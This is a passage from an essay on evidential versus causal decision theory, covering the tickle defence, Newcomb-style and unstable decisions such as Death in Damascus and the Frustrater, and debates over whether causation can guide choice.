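If Fred does not feel the craving, and would still get 1 from smoking, the values are 0 for smoking and −1 for abstaining. Either way, EDT now agrees with CDT that he should smoke, and by the same margin. The craving is bad news, but Fred already knows whether he has it, so abstaining gives him no further evidence about the lesion.

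Eells thought the argument worked without a literal craving. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she has what he called a "metatickle", and her act is no further evidence about the cause. Richard Jeffrey, who formulated the standard version of EDT, argued in 1981 that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not those she began with. By then, he thought, she knows nearly everything she could learn from her act. Arif Ahmed also endorses the tickle defence in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), where he argues that most supposedly realistic conflicts between EDT and CDT are not conflicts.

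The defence also covers some less obvious medical cases. Stern imagines a planet where one gene makes people short and inclined to smoke, and another makes them short and prone to lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short and would find smoking unpleasant. Abstaining would be evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, and therefore that he is short because of the cancer gene. EDT therefore seems to recommend smoking, even though it would not benefit him. But if the smoking gene works through a craving, and Muggsy knows whether he has that craving, his choice gives him no further information about either gene.

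### Agents who do not know what they want

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that a theory of choice should also advise partly rational people, who may be unsure how strong their desires are. Fred might mistake a craving for boredom. The difference between 20% and 2% could then shrink without vanishing, and with Fred's utilities a gap of just over one percentage point is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining.

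Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is demanding too, since an agent must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and leave aside whether people can follow them. This is a fair answer if we are asking which ideal to aim at, but it is less helpful to Fred, who finds it easier to see that smoking does not cause cancer than to inspect his own motives.

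In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz presses the objection against Ahmed, who had suggested that nobody could apply EDT without knowing her own credences and utilities. Schwarz points out that EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, not to work out which act that is. Someone could do this consistently while knowing nothing about her own mind.

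He argues that it also doesn't help much to say that she will discover her desire by deliberating. While she only leans towards smoking, learning that she will smoke would still be bad news. Once she is certain she will smoke, she would learn nothing from that news, but by then she has already made up her mind. The expected utility of abstaining is also then undefined, because it is conditional on an act with probability zero.

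Ahmed gives another argument, meant to require less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT tells the agent to abstain, and she knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining and that, if she abstains, it will be for this reason. Then abstaining would show only that she avoids bad news, which is no evidence about her genes. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

Schwarz answers with a more detailed case. Everyone with the gene wants to smoke so badly that they prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, so they all smoke. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene and only slightly wants to smoke, but knows neither fact. If 10% of people have the gene and 30% of the others smoke, her credence that she has it should be about 0.27 if she smokes and 0 if she abstains. By her actual utilities, smoking is much worse news, so under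 EDT she should abstain. Ahmed's argument does not apply, because she does not know her utilities and so does not know that smoking is worse news.

Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence cannot help, and an evidentialist has to either accept that the agent should abstain or argue that intuitions about her are unreliable. The second option has some appeal, because people who judge that Fred should smoke are probably imagining someone who knows what he wants.

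### Lesions that bypass desire

The defence also assumes that the gene acts through desire. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the case in which the gene instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Two people might want a cigarette equally and both decide to smoke, but the one without the gene fails to light it. Knowing the agent's desires would then not remove the correlation between smoking and the gene.

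Ahmed replies that this changes the agent's options. If the gene may interfere after she has chosen, she can't choose whether to smoke, only whether to try. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. Schwarz finds this convincing, and it seems right, because a theory of choice should assess what the agent can decide rather than everything that may happen to her body afterwards.

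A gene that acts on reasoning is harder to handle. Suppose it makes people think like causalists, so that 90% of causalists and 5% of evidentialists have it. An agent who knows she is an evidentialist should have a credence of 0.05 that she has the gene whether or not she smokes, provided her choice gives her no further evidence about it. EDT then recommends smoking. But if she isn't sure which theory she follows, smoking may be evidence that she is a causalist and therefore has the gene. Her decision rule now plays the role of the tickle, so the defence requires her to recognise it. One suggestion in the forum discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* is that the problem then becomes ill defined, because a lesion that affects reasoning may leave the agent unable to carry out some strategies. For example, it makes little sense to advise her to abstain if the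 gene makes abstaining impossible.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argues that the defence can fail even if deliberation removes every misleading correlation. In his example, a cinemagoer is nearly sure that the popcorn vendor has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal "POPCORN" signal when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly go to buy some only if the signal influences her. Going is therefore strong evidence that there is popcorn. Say that a successful trip is worth 10, a wasted one −10, staying put when there is popcorn −1, and staying put when there is none 0. If her credence that there is popcorn is 0.01, and 0.9 on the supposition that she goes, then:

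V(go) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

U(go) = 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.8

Staying is worth almost 0 by either formula, so EDT recommends going to the lobby and CDT recommends staying. As she becomes confident that she will go, she also becomes confident that there is popcorn. Going may eventually give her no new evidence of popcorn, but only because her deliberation has already led her to expect it. The defence works better for Fred because smoking is the better act whether or not he has the gene, so once the correlation disappears it does not matter how likely he thinks the gene is. An evidentialist can reply that if the cinemagoer knows she is going because of a calculation and not the signal, she has no reason to expect popcorn. But the signal is subliminal, so she may not know whether the signal or the calculation made her go.

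Critics of EDT therefore do better with cases where self-knowledge doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are such cases, including XOR blackmail.

### Does the defence make EDT take both boxes?

If knowing one's own mind removes the correlation between smoking and the gene, it might also remove the correlation between one-boxing and the million. Eells and Jeffrey would have welcomed this, because they wanted EDT to agree with CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT with the tickle defence can recommend both smoking and two-boxing. This would be a serious problem for an evidentialist who wants to one-box.

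To work out what happens, we need a model of deliberation. Let d be the agent's credence that the million is there if she one-boxes, minus her credence that it is there if she two-boxes. By Lewis's threshold, EDT favours one-boxing as long as d exceeds 0.001. Skyrms supposed that she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better, and that d shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about what she will do. If she begins undecided, d is large and she becomes more confident that she will one-box. As her confidence grows, d falls to 0.001, where the two acts look equally good and her confidence stops growing. In Skyrms's words, she is almost sure that she should take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Her deliberation can also end in two-boxing, but only if she starts out nearly certain that she will two-box.

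Huttegger thinks a sophisticated agent would not stop there. While d is above zero, she may still have something to learn about herself, so she should keep thinking. In his model, d continues to shrink after the acts look equally good. Once it falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better, and she eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

Huttegger's conclusion depends on deliberation uncovering everything that links the agent's choice to the forecast. He accepts that it may not, because she may believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. He finds this position odd, since she has to think that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what she does. An evidentialist might find it less odd. Most people have been surprised by a decision of their own, and a friend may have expected that decision without seeing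 anything irrational in it.

Evidentialists usually give a simpler reason for treating the cases differently. Among people with the same craving, smoking is no evidence about the gene. But everyone who faces Newcomb's boxes wants the money and knows it, so this knowledge does not separate those who will take one box from those who will take both. The predictor has forecast which choice the agent's reasoning will lead to, and she does not yet know this herself.

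Another example from Schwarz shows this. You have taken a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter offers you a transparent box with $10 and an opaque box that may hold $1,000, with any winnings going to your favourite charity. She says that she made you the same offer yesterday, after the same pill, and put the $1,000 in today's opaque box only if you took only the opaque box then. You can know exactly how much you care about the charity without knowing what you did yesterday. Since you had the same desires and information then, today's choice is strong evidence of yesterday's.

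This does not entitle evidentialists to one-box whenever someone predicts their choice. If the predictor relies only on something the agent can observe in herself, as with the philosophy student whose classmates all favour two boxes, EDT recommends taking both. But if a lesion were linked to people's final choices in a way that no self-knowledge could explain, EDT would recommend not smoking. Evidentialists have to accept that consequence. FDT avoids it because a lesion does not compute anyone's decision procedure, so FDT recommends both smoking and one-boxing.

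Yudkowsky and Soares find another difference that a causalist should recognise between the two problems. Before the forecast, a follower of CDT has a causal reason to commit to one-boxing, but she has none to commit to not smoking, because that would not make her less likely to get cancer. This shows that we cannot simply transfer the judgement about smoking to Newcomb's problem, although it doesn't show that she should one-box after the forecast.

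### When it is best to do nothing

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022, *Ergo*) concedes that a sophisticated version of EDT gets the smoking case right. He says that, from a causalist's point of view, the tickle defence copies CDT by holding fixed whatever produces a misleading correlation. But he objects that this method cannot reproduce a simple piece of causal reasoning in cases without such a correlation.

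Suppose your computer works well but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You reason that leaving it alone won't affect how likely it is to work and that tampering with it will make that less likely, so you leave it alone. You don't need to know exact probabilities to reach this conclusion.

Vassend argues that EDT cannot make both of your claims true. On his reading, EDT has to express "leaving it alone won't affect how likely it is to work" by saying that the probability that it works, given that you leave it alone, equals the probability that it works. The difficulty is easiest to see if your acts have probabilities too, though Vassend does not assume that they do. Say that the computer works with probability 0.95 if you leave it alone and 0.5 if you tamper with it, and that you are 80% likely to leave it alone. The overall probability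 is:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

Leaving the computer alone therefore raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.95. The overall figure is an average over your options, so if tampering is worse than average, leaving the computer alone must be better. CDT avoids the problem by starting from a model of the computer running undisturbed, which changes if you tamper but not if you do nothing.

An evidentialist can answer that EDT compares the acts with each other, not with the average, and 0.95 is greater than 0.5. She can also put your reasoning in her own terms: computers that people leave alone go on working about as often as before, and computers that amateurs open up work less often. This is enough to rank the options without exact figures. She need not equate having no influence with leaving a probability unchanged, because EDT, as Vassend grants, is compatible with any account of causation.

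Vassend expects the reply that EDT is a rule for using probabilities, not for arriving at them. He answers that EDT and CDT no longer differ if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, and that a complete theory should identify the rational act and explain why it is rational. The first point seems mistaken, because two people who agree about every probability in Newcomb's problem, and about what causes what, can still disagree about whether to weight the outcomes by P(K | A) or by P(K). The second has more force, because most people are confident that they should leave the computer alone because of what they think tampering would cause. But an evidentialist can let causal beliefs shape an agent's credences and still deny that they play any further role in her choice, and in Vassend's example this agent leaves the computer alone, as she should.

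## Decisions in which choosing an option is evidence against it

In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours two-boxing whatever the agent expects herself to do. But in an unstable decision, leaning towards one option makes another look better by CDT's measure. CDT's advice in some unstable decisions looks wrong even to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) gives the best-known early example, *Death in Damascus*, which adapts an older story about a man who meets Death in that city. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment was always there. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in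 advance. The man will die only if the book names the city he is in.

Say that survival is worth 10 and death 0, and let q be the man's credence that the book says Damascus:

U(Damascus) = (1 − q) × 10

U(Aleppo) = q × 10

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, q is 0.01, so Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 9.9. If he changes his mind, the two figures swap. Neither city is ratifiable, which means that CDT does not rank it best once he supposes he has chosen it. For EDT, each city is worth 0.1 whatever he expects to do, so he should be indifferent.

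The man does badly whichever theory he follows. The case shows that CDT's advice can keep changing as he deliberates, but it doesn't show that he has a better option than those CDT recommends.

### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described an unstable decision in which one option does seem clearly better. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives these utilities:

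| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −1,000 | 100 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

Paul's credence that he is a psychopath starts at 0.05 but is 0.9 on the supposition that he presses. So:

U(press) = 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 100 = 45

V(press) = 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 100 = −890

Not pressing is worth 0 on either theory. It therefore seems that Paul should press according to CDT, even though by pressing he would learn that he is probably about to die.

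A causalist can object that this calculation uses a credence Paul could not keep. Schwarz points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that if pressing were rational and Paul knew he was rational, he would expect to press. He could then hardly remain confident that he is not a psychopath. Once his credence that he is one rises above 1/11, pressing has a negative expected utility. But if he decides not to press, he can again be confident that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks better.

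Ahmed argues that CDT is still committed to pressing the button. The argument adds a second button that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing it incurs a small fee but is not evidence of psychopathy, so it is plainly better than doing nothing. If Paul had to press one of the two buttons, then according to CDT he should press the original and save the fee, since his choice would not affect whether he is a psychopath. So pressing the original is better than pressing the second, which is better than doing nothing.

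Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the original button changes with the alternatives. If Paul must press one of the two buttons and expects to follow CDT, he should expect to press the original and so be confident that he is a psychopath. On Solomon's figures, pressing it is then worth −890. If he is also free to do nothing, he should be less confident that he will press. Schwarz seems right, because what someone expects to do depends on what else he could do.

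Some philosophers on both sides think that the button adds little to the older dispute. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, maintains that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem does. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT using what causalists already accept about Newcomb problems. The next two cases are harder for a causalist to dismiss, because each includes an option that protects the agent from the predictor.

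### Dicing with Death

In 2014, Ahmed gave the man in Damascus a third option. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where he goes. Death can predict whether he will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the payoffs for a fee of any size. If the fee is worth 1, they are:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
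| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | 4 on average | 4 on average |

CDT's formula gives the two cities values that add up to 10, whatever the man believes about where Death is. At least one city is therefore worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth 5 minus the fee, so CDT never recommends paying for the toss, however small the fee. But if Death's predictions are 99% accurate, men who choose a city themselves survive 1% of the time, and men who buy the toss survive half the time. EDT therefore values each city at 0.1 and the toss at 4 after the fee. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously buy the toss.

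### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells replace the coin with an envelope that always contains $40. The agent can take the envelope, box A or box B. The two boxes together contain $100, which a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, distributed yesterday:

| | Forecast: box A | Forecast: box B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

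Let a, b and e be the agent's credences that the Frustrater forecast box A, box B and the envelope. They add up to 1. For CDT:

U(A) = 100b + 50e

U(B) = 100a + 50e

U(A) + U(B) = 100a + 100b + 100e = 100

U(envelope) = 40

Two numbers below 50 cannot add up to 100, so at least one box is always worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope.

Now suppose that the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and that its mistakes are split evenly between the other two forecasts. For EDT:

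V(A) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.5

V(B) is also 7.5, and V(envelope) is 40. An agent who leans towards box A should have a credence of about 0.9 that it is empty. Under CDT, box A is then worth $7.50 to her and box B $92.50, but if she switches to B, then by the same reasoning B is probably empty. She will probably leave with nothing when she could have had $40 for certain.

A causalist can explain the poor results of two-boxers in Newcomb's problem by saying that there was never much money in front of them. He cannot explain her poor result this way, because the boxes contain $100 between them whatever the forecast. If she takes an empty box, the other holds the full $100.

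The case does not need an unusually accurate predictor either. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. She thinks commuters tend to reason alike, so choosing a highway is evidence that the other one is faster today. The ferry seems the sensible choice, but CDT can recommend a highway.

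Some causalists remain unconvinced. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer says that judgements about cases have led to an impasse. He therefore presents Two Rooms, a case that adds an earlier decision to the Frustrater. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, the same structure leads causal decision theorists to an outright loss.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

The best-developed causalist reply is that a rational agent should deliberate beyond her first calculation, as Skyrms supposed Newcomb's chooser would. As she leans towards an option, she should revise her beliefs about the predictor, and she should act only once her credences stop changing. They can settle only when every option she might still take looks equally good. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) favours this deliberational version of CDT and holds that a rational person should not be able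 to foresee regretting her decisions.

It works well in Death in Damascus. The man ends up with a credence of 0.5 for each city. Each city is then worth 5, so he is indifferent between them, as he would be under EDT. Paul's deliberation settles when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. If his credence that he is a psychopath given that he does not press is 0.05, he will then be about 5% confident that he will press.

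Causalists disagree about what Paul should do once he reaches this point. The philosopher William Harper thought that such an agent turns himself into a chance device, so Paul would press about one time in 20. James Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent may pick any option to which he still gives some credence. On Joyce's view Paul may press but doesn't have to, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks pressing is irrational.

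Ahmed also asks how Paul could be fairly confident that he will do one thing if he is indifferent between his options. It seems Paul would have to give up control of his choice. Schwarz replies that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay could decide on one and be confident of eating it while still finding them equally good. But he accepts that agents in unstable decisions may have a kind of reduced agency. Their reasons would determine how far they lean towards each option, and some process below the level of reasoning would then make the final choice.

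Longer deliberation does not help CDT with the Frustrater. Leaning towards one box makes the other more attractive, but leaning towards the envelope only makes the boxes more attractive. Solomon shows that the agent's credence that she will take the envelope therefore falls to zero. She ends up evenly divided between the boxes and values each at $50. Yet if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, she should expect to win $7.50 on average. The same problem arises in Dicing with Death if Death can predict how the man will break the tie. He values each city at 5, refuses to pay for the toss, and expects to die.

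### Predicting an undecided agent

Lu doubts that Death could predict how the man will break the tie. If Death cannot, being undecided is as good as tossing a coin and costs nothing, so the man should refuse the merchant's offer, as CDT recommends. Lu considers that Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but the man has never been in this situation before. Death might instead simulate the man's reasoning, but that would show only that the man ends up evenly divided.

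The second point is unconvincing. The man's final choice may seem random to him but have causes that Death could know about. If the man were a deterministic computer program, a complete simulation of him would include the process that breaks the tie. A follower of CDT could also face an exact copy of itself, which would break every tie the same way.

In another post, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz works out how each theory does on different assumptions about what Death can predict. With f for the fee, the average payoffs are:

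| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the man breaks a tie | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the man breaks a tie | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does worse in the first two rows, so a critic of CDT has to stipulate the third. Schwarz, who is sympathetic to CDT, argues that CDT does not recommend indecision there. If the man knows that Death can predict how he will break the tie, remaining undecided means almost certain death, and every definite option looks better. But if he is sure that he will buy the toss, going straight to a city looks better than buying it, because he has the same chance of survival without paying the fee. On this view, CDT approves of no option and no state of indecision. Schwarz suggests that CDT might need an extra rule for such cases, and notes that a rule favouring the best of these unstable states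 would have the man buy the toss.

Spencer and Wells also assume that the agent in the Frustrater cannot randomise, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes randomising. Otherwise, she could choose a box at random without the Frustrater foreseeing which. She would then win $50 on average and would be right to ignore the envelope.

Lu's second defence grants that Death can predict the man's choice. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's tiny movements. A gadget can randomise the direction of the kick at the last moment, but it leaves the kicker with a small scar. The kicker should use it, and CDT agrees, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading the kick. Now suppose the goalkeeper instead decides which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then leave a scar without helping. He suspects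 that people favour the merchant's coin because they picture the first goalkeeper when Death is really like the second.

This may explain some people's reactions, but the example of the second goalkeeper hardly settles the matter. If he still saves 99% of ordinary penalties but only half of those taken with the gadget, many people will want the gadget. Lu admits that followers of CDT will do badly if Death can predict them and they cannot randomise, but says that they are merely in a bad situation. Yet a man who buys the toss is in the same situation, since Death is waiting in one city and the other is safe.

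### Aversion to risk

Solomon thinks that people favour the envelope because it is safe. Ordinary expected utility theory can allow for some caution, since someone may refuse to stake her savings on a fair coin toss because she values a second fortune less than the first. Solomon means a more controversial aversion to risk in utility itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak has built this aversion into a version of CDT, in which an option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus the weighted value of each possible improvement on it. The weight is a function of p, the probability of doing at least that well, such as p² rather than p itself.

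Suppose that the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater forecast the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Taking box A then gives her a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100. Its risk-weighted value is:

0 + 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

The envelope is still worth 40, so she should take it. If she also deliberates until her beliefs settle, and the Frustrater is 90% accurate, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. With the same weighting, pressing the psychopath button is worth −7.25 on Paul's initial credences, so he should not press. According to Solomon, causalists can either adopt the risk-averse version of CDT or dismiss the intuition about the envelope as irrational caution.

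Neither option removes the instability. If the agent's credence that the Frustrater predicted she would take the envelope rises to 0.9, and she divides the rest equally between the boxes, each box has a risk-weighted value of 45.25 and she should not take the envelope. Solomon accepts that his theory only sometimes permits taking the envelope. He says that an argument for always taking it would have to use the probability that a box is empty given that the agent takes that box, a kind of reasoning causalists have already rejected.

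Risk aversion also seems to be the wrong explanation. Suppose the envelope contained a ticket with a 50% chance of $80. With credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the risk-weighted value of the ticket is 80 × 0.5² = 20, less than the 31.25 for a box. The ticket still looks like the better choice, because it pays out half the time, while the box she takes will nearly always be empty. In Dicing with Death, too, the toss is no safer than a city by this measure. Solomon agrees that risk aversion makes no difference there, and takes this as a sign that his explanation does not apply too widely. But a causalist then has no answer to Dicing with Death, which is a very similar case.

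### Taking the envelope and both boxes

In each of these cases, EDT gives the verdict that critics of CDT want. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses problems like Death in Damascus to argue for FDT instead. If the Frustrater makes its forecast by modelling the agent's decision procedure, FDT also recommends the envelope. It is less clear that FDT helps with the psychopath button, because psychopathy, like a lesion, is not a computation of anyone's decision procedure.

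But someone can reject CDT's formula in these cases without accepting either theory. One suggestion is to choose among ratifiable options whenever there are any, and to use EDT's formula only when there are none. Neither the envelope nor the boxes are ratifiable, so this rule uses EDT's formula and recommends the envelope. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes, the only ratifiable option.

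Spencer and Wells reject the rule because of an example from Skyrms with three shells, J, K and L. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would choose J, then J contains $1 and the others nothing. If it forecast K, then K contains $9, L contains $10 and J is empty. If it forecast L, then L contains $9, K contains $10 and J is again empty. Only J is ratifiable, so an agent who follows the rule takes J and can expect about $1, when she could expect about $9 from either of the other shells.

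Spencer and Wells argue that causal dominance is false, then propose a different limit on causal reasoning. In their Semi-Frustrater case, an agent presses a white or a black button with either hand and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. It is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand but only 50% of the time about people who use their left. Using the right hand earns an extra $5.

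Whichever box contains the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Causal dominance therefore rules out using the left hand. But people who use their left hand average $50, compared with $15 for those who use their right. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand, so premise 4 of the dominance argument for two-boxing is false as it stands.

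Spencer and Wells still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A weaker principle supports this choice, that an agent should choose an option if it does better than every other, whatever the facts outside her causal influence. Taking both boxes meets this condition, but no option in the Semi-Frustrater case does. In their explanation, the cases differ in whether the agent can know both what she will choose and that this option would in fact pay the most. Someone who takes both boxes can know this, but someone who presses a button with her right hand cannot, because choosing that button is evidence that the money is in the other box.

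A two-boxer who would take the envelope can therefore give up CDT's formula without accepting that non-causal links matter in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist can answer that EDT also recommends taking the envelope and uses a single formula, while Spencer and Wells need another rule for cases where the agent cannot know which option would pay most. That simplicity is a real advantage, but it should do little to persuade someone who is confident that leaving the thousand behind is a mistake.

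Ahmed has suggested to Spencer and Wells that evidentialists could reject their standard, which favours the option that would in fact pay most. He proposes asking instead what the agent would expect from each option if she knew every relevant fact for which her choice provides no evidence. Spencer and Wells reply with a Frustrater case in which box A happens to contain the $100. Given all the facts, including those she cannot know, the agent ought to take box A, but Ahmed's standard still favours the envelope because her choice is evidence about what the boxes contain.

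## Doubts about causation as a guide to choice

Lewis's formula, causal dominance and the weaker principle of Spencer and Wells all depend on a distinction between what an agent causally influences and what she does not. Some critics say that fundamental physics contains no causes, so this distinction corresponds to nothing in the world. Others point out that philosophers cannot agree on what causation is. Still others accept that causation exists, but ask why someone who wants a million dollars should care whether her act causes her to have it or is only a sign that she will.

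### Causes and physics

Russell (1912) argued that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm. The equations astronomers use relate the whole state of the solar system at one time to its whole state at another. They work in both directions and do not identify one event as the cause of another. The philosopher John Norton has since compared causes to caloric, the fluid that an older physics used to explain heat. In his view, both ideas are useful in limited settings, but neither describes anything fundamental in nature.

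Taken literally, this would create problems for causalists beyond Newcomb's problem. If no act influences anything, every fact lies outside the agent's influence, and causal dominance supports a student's decision not to study on the grounds that he will pass or fail anyway. So CDT needs causation to be real in some sense.

The best-known reply to Russell is Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), in which she argues that we cannot learn from correlations alone which strategies work. TIAA, a company that insures college teachers, had written to tell her that its customers live longer on average than other people with life insurance, but the company admitted that buying a policy would not make her live longer. She also cites French canal builders, who discovered that spraying oil on swamps is a good way to stop malaria spreading and that burying contaminated blankets is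 useless. These facts do not depend on what anyone believes or wants.

Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it more strongly, and that smokers happen to exercise more. Here are some invented figures for a population in which half the people smoke, and in which 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers exercise:

| | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers with heart disease |
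|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who do not | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 16% | 25% |

Smoking raises the risk in both groups but looks protective overall. Cartwright's solution is to hold exercise fixed. If someone has not yet settled whether he will exercise, she weights each group by its probability, which here is one half:

Smoking: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

Not smoking: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

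As in the CDT formula, the weights do not depend on the act. But the method works only if we hold the right things fixed. Berkeley's graduate school was once accused of discrimination because it rejected a larger share of women than of men. In most of its 85 departments, however, women did about as well as men. They had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This was a good defence because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. The school would have had no defence if the gap had disappeared only when applicants were sorted by how well they could roller-skate. The admission figures do not show which way of sorting is right, so we must already know something about causes.

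Russell may still be right about physics. According to *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature* (2022), Hartry Field has suggested that reconciling Russell with Cartwright is the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. *Causal Fictionalism* (Eagle 2023) returns to a reconciliation that Eagle and others had proposed earlier, on which causation is not a relation in fundamental physics but we cannot do without it in practice. That seems to be enough for CDT. Money and predictors do not appear in the equations of physics either, and that is no reason for an agent to ignore them. Deterministic laws and quantum correlations may cause trouble for CDT in particular decisions, but that is a different objection.

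### Whether EDT can do without causes

This dispute matters for EDT too, even though EDT never mentions causes, because an evidentialist has to get her conditional probabilities from somewhere. Suppose someone in the population above does not know whether he will exercise and bases his credences on the overall figures. Smoking is then good news about his heart, since his risk is 16% if he smokes and 25% if he does not. To avoid this result, an evidentialist has to explain why the overall figures do not apply to him. She can say that smoking will not make him exercise, which is a causal claim. Or she can use the tickle defence and say that he already knows how inclined he is to exercise, but this assumes something about what leads people to exercise.

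Thirty years later, Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, kept her conclusion but said that her argument for it "was no good". Her method tests whether one thing causes another, but we can't use it to predict what will happen when we act, because we usually change several things at once. California, for example, quickly reduced class sizes across the state to improve reading. Smaller classes may well help, but the state did not have enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and reading scores did not rise.

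On the other hand, a correlation that is not causal can be a good guide. When Cartwright married the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, he was retiring from Oxford and had an offer from Stanford. He told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. Cartwright thinks he was right, because he would get the insurance by becoming a professor in California. She concludes that we can predict the results of an act from any claim that stays true when we act in the way we actually will.

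This seems to support EDT, but a causalist can explain Hampshire's reasoning too, since moving to California would cause both the policy and the longer life. Cartwright also points out that we need a way to tell in advance which correlations will last. She thinks we usually do this by understanding the arrangement of parts that produces them, as we do with a toaster. So evidentialists still need to know how things work, but they use this knowledge only to judge what is likely given an act, while causalists also use it to decide which correlations matter.

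### What counts as a cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) asks what makes it true that one billiard ball caused another to fall into a pocket. Philosophers have given several answers. On a counterfactual account, the first ball's motion was a cause if the second would not have fallen in without it. On a probabilistic account like Cartwright's, a cause makes its effect more probable in every situation that is alike in all other causal respects. On an interventionist account, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening only on the first. On a process account, a physical process must lead from the cause to the effect.

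These accounts usually agree, but Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, discuss a case in which CDT's advice depends on which one we use. The philosopher Michael Dummett imagined discovering that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. The pattern lasts for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying the word. Suppose that a fifth of the envelopes he opens in silence contain a bill, always for 100 pence. For EDT, the values in pence are:

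V(click) = −2

V(silence) = 0.2 × (−100) = −20

In 1954, Dummett held a process account on which a cause starts a process and its remote effects come later. On that account, nothing he says today can affect what somebody posted yesterday. If b is his credence that there is a bill in the envelope, then for CDT:

U(click) = −100b − 2

U(silence) = −100b

So Dummett should keep his two pence. But by 1964 Dummett accepted that a cause can come after its effect. Cartwright also leaves this possibility open. She doubts that anyone will find a convincing example, but thinks that if a later event made an earlier one more probable in every test situation, it might well count as its cause. If saying "Click!" does prevent the bill, the CDT values are −2 and −20, the same as for EDT, and Dummett should pay. The facts about the envelopes are the same in both calculations.

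The lack of an agreed definition of causation is not enough to refute CDT. EDT relies on probability, and philosophers also disagree about what probability is. A causalist needs to worry only if plausible accounts of causation differ about the case she faces. But if Price and Liu are right, Newcomb's problem is such a case.

### Why an agent should care

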